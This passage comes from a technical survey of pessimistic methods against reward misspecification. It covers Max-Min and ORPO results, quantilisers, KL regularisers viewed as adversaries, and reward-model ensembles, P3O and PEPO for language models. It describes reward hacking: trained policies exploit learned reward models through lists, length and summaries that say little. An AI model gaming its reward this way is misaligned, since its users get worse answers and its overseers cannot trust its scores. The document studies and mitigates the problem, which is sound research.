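| Traffic: Max-Min | 12.7 | 3.6 | −268 |
| Traffic: linear Max-Min | 16.5 | 2.4 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic: ORPO | −1.0 | 1.8 | −5,310,000 |
| Pandemic: ORPO, better classifier | 1.2 | 1.2 | −4,460,000 |
| Pandemic: Max-Min | 1.3 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Pandemic: linear Max-Min | 3.7 | 7.6 | −682,000 |
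| Glucose: ORPO | 6,000 | 100 | −27.5 |
| Glucose: ORPO, better classifier | 6,300 | 116 | −8.8 |
| Glucose: Max-Min | 6,300 | 103 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes: ORPO | 6.3 | 6.8 | −1.5 |
| Tomatoes: ORPO, better classifier | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Tomatoes: Max-Min | 4.6 | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot: ORPO | 8.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Chatbot: Max-Min | 5.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min had the best worst-case return in every task except tomatoes. In the chatbot task, it also beat an ensemble of five reward models on both worst-case and true return. But its gain in true return was about a quarter smaller than ORPO's in the traffic and tomato tasks, and about a third smaller in the chatbot task.

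Every policy in the table has a negative worst-case return, so none has a guaranteed gain. The reference policy's worst-case return is zero, so training did not find the maximin policy in any task, even though it started from the reference policy in traffic, pandemic and glucose. The reported returns imply that Max-Min's χ² was about 80,000 in traffic, where it needed to be below 14.5, and about 57,000 in glucose, where the limit was 55,500. So the results show that Max-Min reduces the possible damage, but not that it delivers the guarantee in the formula.

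One likely reason is that the ratio L is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO classifier learned almost nothing in the traffic environment, where its loss stayed near 1.4, about the same as guessing. Training it for longer improved worst-case returns wherever they tried it, but lowered the true return in the traffic and tomato environments.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

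If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there. That reward can be arbitrarily low, so any policy that visits the pair has an infinitely bad worst case. To compare policies, Liu and colleagues excluded such visits from the worst-case returns above and reported their frequency separately.

In the tomato environment, Max-Min spent about 0.001% of its time on such pairs, compared with 0.003% for ORPO with the better classifier and 0.025% for the original ORPO. Max-Min is therefore the safer choice if unseen behaviour can be bad enough. But it overtakes ORPO with the better classifier only if that behaviour is at least about 13,500 standard deviations worse than the reference policy's average.

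In larger tasks, even counting these visits is hard. The classifier found none in the pandemic or glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues suggest it may have been unable to recognise them.

### Rewards built from known features

The full set contains many implausible rewards, so the linear version of Max-Min keeps only those that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the designer has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. The adversary then chooses the worst weights that give the required correlation.

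Liu and colleagues tested the policies against two sets of linear rewards. The first used the proxy's own features. The second used the true reward's features, which replace speed with journey time in traffic and add political cost in pandemic. The table shows worst-case returns:

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
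|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the right features, linear Max-Min achieved a positive worst-case return, which none of the policies did against the full set. This gain disappeared in both tasks when the true features differed from its training features. Max-Min was unaffected, although linear Max-Min still did better in the pandemic task.

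The adversary's weights can also help a designer see what is missing. In the pandemic environment, the worst reward for the linear policy put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, far more than on any other feature. The researchers could see this only because they had included political cost in the list of features. They did not try the linear version in the glucose environment because choosing among the many health measures would have required medical knowledge.

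### Choosing the correlation

Both methods need a value for r, but measuring r requires knowing the true reward for at least some behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for r. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.4, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. A policy with E = 1 and χ² = 1.1 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.11 if r is 0.4, but could lose up to 0.09 if r is 0.22. The guarantee rises with r for any policy with a positive proxy gain, so the lower end of the interval is the cautious choice.

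Without labels, they trained policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and mostly kept the one with the best worst-case return. This comparison is not quite fair, because a higher r means a smaller set of rewards and so a milder worst case. In the tomato environment they used r = 0.4, although r = 0.2 had a better worst-case return (−0.7 rather than −1.4). The policy trained with r = 0.4 spent much less time on unseen behaviour.

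The results depended heavily on the value chosen. With nine values tested on each of the four tasks other than the chatbot, Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy in 23 of 36 cases, which is reward hacking by definition. ORPO did so in 21, though the corresponding values of λ covered only a narrow range.

The Max-Min policy trained with r = 0.1 had the lowest true reward of the nine in traffic, glucose and tomatoes, even though a low r should in theory keep the policy close to the reference. This suggests that much of the problem comes from training and from estimating L, which a better choice of r would not fix.

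Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value of r, around 0.3 or 0.4, but this would have led to reward hacking in pandemic and glucose. They also propose minimising the largest regret over all values of r, but have not yet tested this.

### The adversary behind an ordinary penalty

Many learning methods reward a policy for randomness or penalise it for departing from a reference policy, often without mention of worst cases. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to optimising the policy for the worst-case reward within a particular set.

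The proof is short for the KL penalty. In a given state, let π₀(a) be the reference policy's probability of action a, and let 1/β be the strength of the penalty. An adversary lowers the reward of each action by Δ(a), or raises it if Δ(a) is negative, subject to

Σ π₀(a) · e^(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

Define q(a) = π₀(a) · e^(βΔ(a)). These numbers sum to at most one, so Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / q(a)) cannot be negative for any policy π. Writing out q gives

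Σ π(a) · Δ(a) ≤ (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The left side is the policy's average loss to the adversary, and the right side is the KL penalty. The two are equal when Δ(a) = (1/β) · log(π(a) / π₀(a)). Subtracting the penalty is therefore the same as subtracting the worst loss the adversary can cause.

Suppose the reference policy takes each of two actions half the time, β is 1, and the learner takes the first action 90 per cent of the time. The adversary lowers the first action's reward by 0.59 and raises the second's by 1.61. The average loss is 0.37, which equals the penalty.

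The same argument gives the sets for other penalties, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality doing the work for ORPO:

| Penalty or bonus | Changes it guards against |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Σ e^(βΔ) ≤ 1 over the actions in each state |
| KL penalty on actions | Σ π₀ · e^(βΔ) ≤ 1 over the actions in each state |
| KL penalty on occupancy | Σ μ_ref · e^(βΔ) ≤ 1 over all state-action pairs |
| ORPO's penalty, λ · √χ² | avg(Δ) = 0 and avg(Δ²) ≤ λ² |

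Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine (2021) studied the entropy bonus. Oddly, their set of rewards leaves out the one the policy trained on. With two actions and no change to the reward, the sum in the first row is 2, which exceeds the limit. Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty from a uniformly random policy. This shifts the objective by a constant, so the best policy stays the same, but the set now includes the training reward. Husain and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result for any convex penalty.

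These sets may not match the mistakes that designers make. With a KL penalty on actions, the adversary can lower the reward of one action in a state only by raising the reward of another. But if a designer forgets that lava is dangerous, the proxy reward is too high for every action on lava. Penalties on occupancy allow this kind of error, because the adversary can lower the reward of every action in one state and compensate by raising rewards in other states.

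Brekelmans and colleagues show what the adversary does in a small grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water, which is a mistake few designers would make when specifying a reward.

The assumed errors may also differ in size from the real ones. Under the KL penalty on actions, the adversary can lower an action's reward by at most (1/β) · log(1/π₀(a)). With β = 1, this is 0.7 for an action the reference policy takes half the time and 4.6 for one it takes 1 per cent of the time. Being more suspicious of rare actions is reasonable, but real errors may exceed these limits. A designer who sets β only by how well training goes is also choosing which errors to guard against, probably without checking whether they are plausible.

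### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the damage from a wrong proxy without assuming that the proxy correlates with the true reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). The quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities, instead of taking the action with the highest proxy reward.

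No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. So for any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer has thought of it,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) · (reference policy's expected cost)

If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound is useful only when the reference policy rarely causes disasters. The same quantiliser could cause a disaster with every choice if the reference policy causes one in 100 choices.

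Limiting the damage does not guarantee an improvement. A quantiliser has χ² = 1/q − 1, so the earlier condition determines how strongly the proxy must correlate with the true reward to guarantee a gain. If proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the correlation must exceed about 0.60 when taking the top half, 0.81 for the top tenth, and 0.96 for the top hundredth.

The bound also weakens quickly if the quantiliser chooses each step of a task separately. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Sampling whole plans limits the factor to 10, but the designer then needs a reference policy that can produce complete plans and a proxy that can score them.

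## Using pessimism with learned reward models for language models

When a chatbot gives one answer to each prompt, choosing that answer is a bandit problem in which every possible answer is an option. People cannot score them all, so developers train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, and use its scores as a proxy reward. The scores are least reliable for answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and a policy optimised for high scores will tend to produce such answers.

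### How the score and the quality come apart

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The model learns scores that make those choices as probable as possible. Most developers calculate these probabilities from the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, described earlier.

Developers can use the reward model's scores in two ways. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for this.

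Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in 2022 using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept improving, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

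Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model chooses among N answers from a language model, can become less accurate as N grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested it with a small language model on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers per problem. Generating more answers cannot remove a correct one from the list, so the reward model must have chosen wrong answers more often.

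Many developers now avoid the problem by training on tasks where a program can check the answer, but some tasks have no such check. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

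### Combining several reward models

The simplest pessimistic remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four of five reward models give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean (2 against 1.5), but the second has the higher minimum, and it also scores higher under the variance penalty if λ is greater than 1/8.

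| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The first answer has the higher mean score, but both pessimistic rules rank the second higher. If the fifth model's low score for the first answer reflects a real fault, the pessimistic rules are right.

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree. They either selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt or trained the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

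In best-of-N sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule overoptimised, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

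Taking the minimum separately for each answer is more pessimistic than maximin over the reward models. Suppose one reward model scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.3, and another scores them at 0, 1 and 0.3. A maximin policy picks A and B equally often, for an average reward of 0.5 under either model. The minimum rule scores A and B at 0, so it picks C, for a reward of 0.3. This rule lets the adversary switch reward models between answers, as the Lavaland robot let it do between steps.

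The minimum also depends on each reward model's zero point, which preference comparisons don't determine. If one model adds 5 to all its scores for a prompt, it will rarely supply the minimum, even for the responses it ranks lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

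Ensembles also take more memory and computation than one reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

### Pessimism from the comparisons themselves

A learner can also calculate its uncertainty from the comparisons it has seen. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proposed this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner finds the weights ŵ that best explain the comparisons, then keeps every set of weights within a certain distance of ŵ. Distance counts for more in directions that the comparisons have tested often. The matrix that measures it is

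M = Σ (difference in features) · (difference in features)ᵀ, summed over the comparisons

If v is the difference between an answer's features and those of a reference answer, the lowest value of w · v over the allowed weights is

ŵ · v − c · √(vᵀ M⁻¹ v)

where c sets the size of the set. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of accuracy and four between answers that differ by one unit of humour. The estimated weights are 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for humour, and c is 2. One more unit of accuracy is worth at least 1 − 2/√100 = 0.8, and one more unit of humour at least 1.5 − 2/√4 = 0.5. A learner that uses the estimated weights makes its answers funnier, while a pessimistic one makes them more accurate.

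Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the pessimistic policy does well when the data cover a good policy, even where trusting the best estimate fails. However, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as rarely applicable, because their way of computing uncertainty gives little guidance for modern language models. Eisenstein and colleagues say that such sets account for a shortage of comparisons, but not for faults in the features the model learned before it saw any.

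The same idea works for best-of-N sampling if the learner picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate such bounds while estimating how reliable different annotators are. The expected loss from their rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons.

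### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They start from a reward model that gives a probability distribution p over each answer's reward r instead of a single score. An adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

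min over Q of ( average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) )

To solve this, let Z = E[exp(−r/β)], with the average taken under p, and define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z

Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging shows that the adversary's total equals

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

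effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

This adversary resembles the one implicit in a KL penalty on the policy, but it changes the probabilities of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves.

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward becomes

μ − σ²/2β

Suppose answer A has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and answer B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their effective rewards are 2.0 − 0.5/β and 1.6 − 0.02/β, which are equal at β = 1.2. B has the higher effective reward when β is below 1.2, and A has the higher one when β is above it. At β = 1, B scores 1.58 and A scores 1.5, while at β = 2, A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.59.

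The three ensemble rules correspond to different choices in this formula:

- As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the mean.
- As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum over the ensemble.
- The variance penalty is the normal case, with λ = 1/2β.

The variance penalty can go wrong when the scores are far from normal. For the first answer in the earlier example, with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the two calculations give:

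| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives the answer a score of −6, although the lowest score from any reward model is −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the ensemble's scores could produce a value that low.

They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five reward models, with a typical error of about 71 per cent. If the estimate of A's variance ranges from 0.29 to 1.71, the β at which B overtakes A ranges from about 0.3 to 2.1.

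To avoid an extra setting, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two values can differ. Sharing β can produce very strong pessimism. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked well in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value they found best for best-of-N sampling. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether the shared setting works in practice.

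The formula is also not itself a reason to be pessimistic. The same paper derives an optimistic counterpart, β · log E[exp(r/β)], by Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary. That version rewards uncertainty, and at β = 1 it raises A's score from 2.0 to 2.5. A developer therefore needs a separate reason, such as the optimiser's curse, to choose the pessimistic version.

### Errors that every reward model shares

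If all the reward models make the same mistake, they give the same score. The variance is then zero and the minimum equals the mean, so none of these rules lowers the score.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often this happens. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed more about answers from optimised policies, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

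Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were therefore more useful. In a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, a larger reward model preferred the summaries these ensembles selected to the original policy's summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. Taking the mean of an ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the more pessimistic rules, which suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging out independent errors.

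Reinforcement learning still found errors that all the reward models shared:

- About 8 per cent of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries became twice as long when the reward models judged their overall quality.
- Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the reward models judged their factual accuracy, because a summary that says little contains few mistakes.

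Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They argue that this is because ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more members to an ensemble with a shared bias makes the policy converge to the one that is best for the biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve GSM8K problems using judgements from several language models instead of the correct answers. Training was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy eventually fell while the judges' scores kept rising.

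Baldo and colleagues address shared errors without pessimism. In their method, Dynalize, a language model regularly reads samples of the policy's output and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model applies these penalties to every answer. Dynalize allowed longer training and improved the final results, and the gains remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method presumably misses habits that the language model does not recognise as bad.

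### Searching for a preference model that objects

An ensemble contains only the reward models that training happens to produce. A more thorough approach is to search for a model that fits the comparisons but rates the policy's answers poorly. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, using preference models, which take two answers and predict which one people would prefer. Such a model can represent circular preferences, which a single score for each answer cannot.

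Pessimism about preferences, unlike pessimism about rewards, can make a policy choose answers nobody has evaluated. Suppose people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and nobody has compared either with answer 3. Pessimism about rewards would give answer 3 a low score, so the policy would avoid it. In the preference game, the policy tries to beat an opponent who also chooses answers. If the policy always picks answer 1, the opponent picks answer 3, which in the worst case always wins. The policy can protect itself only by also picking answer 3, since an answer ties with itself. The maximin policy therefore picks answers 1 and 3 half the time each.

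Gupta and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent choose only answers that the data cover well. The policy can then always choose answer 1. They prove that people prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered policy at least half the time, minus an error that depends on how much the possible preference models differ on the data.

Their practical algorithm, P3O, replaces this strict limit with penalties and alternates between two updates:

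1. Change the policy so that the current preference model favours its answers over those of an average of its recent versions.
2. Change the preference model so that it favours the policy's answers less, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions on the preference data.

A simpler version, PRPO, uses a reward model instead. Gupta and colleagues tested both on summarisation, with a policy of 770 million parameters, and on a helpful assistant with 8 billion. They compared them with two standard methods, REINFORCE and direct preference optimisation (DPO), and with Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. A separate language model judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred P3O's answers, with each method at its best point in training:

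| P3O compared with | Summarisation | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

The loss to Nash-EMA may be due to the judge's preference for long answers. Nash-EMA's answers were 40 to 50 per cent longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the researchers also instructed the judge to favour conciseness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

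P3O and PRPO largely avoided the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues had found in ensembles. The model trained with REINFORCE wrote almost every assistant answer as a list, while those trained with the two pessimistic methods stayed closer to the data. A likely reason is that the second update can lower the score of lists whenever the comparisons do not clearly support them, whereas an ensemble can do so only if at least one of its members already scores lists low. The explicit adversary in Max-Min may have beaten an ensemble in the chatbot test for the same reason.

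In the summarisation task, REINFORCE had a smaller KL divergence from the original policy than P3O and PRPO did, but it was the only one of the three that exploited length. A small KL divergence is therefore not good evidence that a policy has avoided reward hacking.

### Caution when choosing among many answers

Yu and colleagues' method for best-of-N sampling measures how unfamiliar an answer is, rather than how much reward models disagree about it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The prediction error should be low for typical answers and high for unusual ones. When choosing an answer, the method subtracts a multiple of this error from each candidate's score. Yu and colleagues call this caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards exploring programs for reaching states they cannot predict.

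They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it there, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on the varied puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard. Each entry in the table gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers per problem:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Caution only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
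| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the best rule was to choose the most typical answer without using the reward model. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those tests, and adding caution only reduced the harm from using it.

In a separate comparison on GSM8K, raising the weight on caution from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy with 512 answers from 72.5 to 81.0 per cent. A developer without an answer key would need an audit to choose the weight.

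### Pessimism without a separate reward model

DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β reveals the reward it maximises. Apart from a constant for each prompt, that reward is

β · log( policy's probability of the answer / reference policy's probability )

DPO adjusts a language model's probabilities for its answers until the rewards they imply explain people's choices. It can still overoptimise, because the implied reward may be badly wrong for answers the data hardly cover.

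Barla and colleagues add pessimism with a method called PEPO. They divide the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each, using a slightly modified version of DPO. To generate an answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives to each candidate and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The full method also adjusts each policy's probabilities for differences in their zero points.) Suppose there are two policies and three possible answers:

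| Answer | First policy | Second policy | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Neither policy's favourite wins. PEPO mostly picks Y, which both consider reasonable.

A program cannot list every possible answer, so it draws one from a single policy. It accepts that answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In this example it accepts half the time. The more the policies disagree, the longer it takes to accept an answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could output "I do not know" after too many rejections. For their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

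Single-policy coverage is enough for PEPO, though the proof covers only problems with a limited number of prompts and answers. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, PEPO does not require the probability of each answer under the policy that produced the data. This is useful because developers often train on answers from other companies' models.

In experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO improved and stayed level. A judge compared PEPO and two other pessimistic methods, each at its best point, with the original model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge preferred PEPO 76.1 per cent of the time and the other two methods 70.7 and 69.7 per cent of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 per cent. PEPO also did well with a 34-billion-parameter model.

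Two or three policies were enough to prevent overoptimisation. Using more made results worse for two of the models, because each policy had less data. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate each answer, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further. Ahmed, Wang and Wang avoid the second problem by fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model to optimise the worst-case reward in a set that depends on the data.

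### When pessimism costs too much

Pessimism does harm when the best answers are unlike the training data. Suppose a new kind of answer has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. At β = 1, its effective reward is 3 − 2 = 1, so it loses to answer B's 1.58 even though its expected reward is nearly twice B's. Collecting a few comparisons that include such answers would be better than rejecting them all.

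A KL penalty is a cruder way than pessimism to keep a policy away from unfamiliar outputs, and it can exclude good policies as well as bad ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to give pessimistic scores, so that PPO can optimise it without a KL penalty. The resulting policy produced good answers despite a large KL divergence from the reference policy, so a strong penalty would have ruled it out.

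The choice between worst-case value and worst-case regret also matters here. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) lets an adversary change the scores of the answers to a prompt by a total of at most δ. Suppose two answers score 1.0 and 0.8, δ is 0.5, and the policy picks the first with probability p.

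If the policy maximises its worst-case value, the adversary subtracts 0.5 from the score of whichever answer is more likely. The policy then does best at p = 0.5, even though the first answer scored higher. If the policy instead minimises its worst-case regret, the adversary raises the score of an answer that the policy picks too rarely. The policy then does best at p = 0.7, so it still hedges but favours the answer with the higher score.

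In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the version based on worst-case value did worse than ordinary PPO. Its best gold score during training was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for the related method GRPO and 1.43 for the version based on regret. These scores don't measure how much each policy declined afterwards.

Conservative training may make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up the periods when the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, exceeded accuracy relative to its own starting value. This total rose from 31 at the lowest β to 43 at the middle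 level and 146 at the highest.

This is weak evidence, because with only three settings a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The versions with a higher β also had a stronger penalty in the second stage, so two things changed at once. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied and easier to exploit, but the three policies were almost equally random after the first stage. The experiment is a reason to test conservative settings before relying on them, but it does not show that conservatism generally backfires.

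### Different people and different guesses

Some methods apply maximin across groups of people rather than across guesses about one objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, learns separate reward functions for groups with different preferences, then trains a policy to maximise the value for the worst-off group.

Maximin can involve the same arithmetic whether the reward functions are guesses about what one person wants or descriptions of what two groups want. Suppose a short answer is worth 10 under one reward function and 2 under another, while a long answer is worth 6 under both. Maximin picks the long answer in either case. If the functions are guesses about one person, that person can say which is right, and the learner can stop hedging. If they describe two groups, both are right, and more comparisons will only confirm that the groups disagree.

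The probabilities also mean different things. If the first function has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the short answer has an expected value of 9.2, and someone who prefers the long answer needs a reason to distrust the 0.9 or to fear the bad case. If 90 per cent of people belong to the first group, someone can accept that figure and still prefer the long answer on grounds of fairness, arguing that a large benefit to the majority does not justify serving the minority badly.

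An ensemble trained on everyone's pooled comparisons does not protect the minority. All its members learn mostly from the majority, so they may agree that the short answer is better. A developer who wants to protect smaller groups has to identify them, or at least model their preferences separately, before applying maximin.
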